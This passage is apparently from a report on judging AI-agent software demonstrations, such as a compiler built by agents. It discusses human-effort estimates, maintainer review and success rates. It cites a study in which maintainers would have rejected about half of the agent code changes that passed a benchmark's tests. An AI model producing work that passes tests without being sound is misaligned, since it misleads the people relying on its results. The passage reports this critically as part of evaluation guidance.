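| Human help | Carlini found tests, wrote checking programs and worked out how to divide the kernel job |

An estimate of human effort has to refer to what the agents actually built. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, a critic doubted that the compiler represented a year of work but accepted that it was more than a month's work. Greenblatt replied that a full replacement for GCC would have been a much stronger result, requiring far more than ten times the human effort. If a report doesn't say which product its estimate covers, readers can't tell whether it is for the compiler the agents built or for a full GCC replacement.

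METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed a popular programming benchmark's tests. A report on a large program should therefore include the opinion of someone who would have to maintain it, as well as its test results.

Demonstrations omit the success rate more often than any other item. A single success is weak evidence of a high rate, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much better evidence, because an agent would need a success rate of about 74% to have even a 5% chance of that result. At just under $20,000 per compiler, ten attempts would cost Anthropic less than $200,000, plus the time of anyone who helps.
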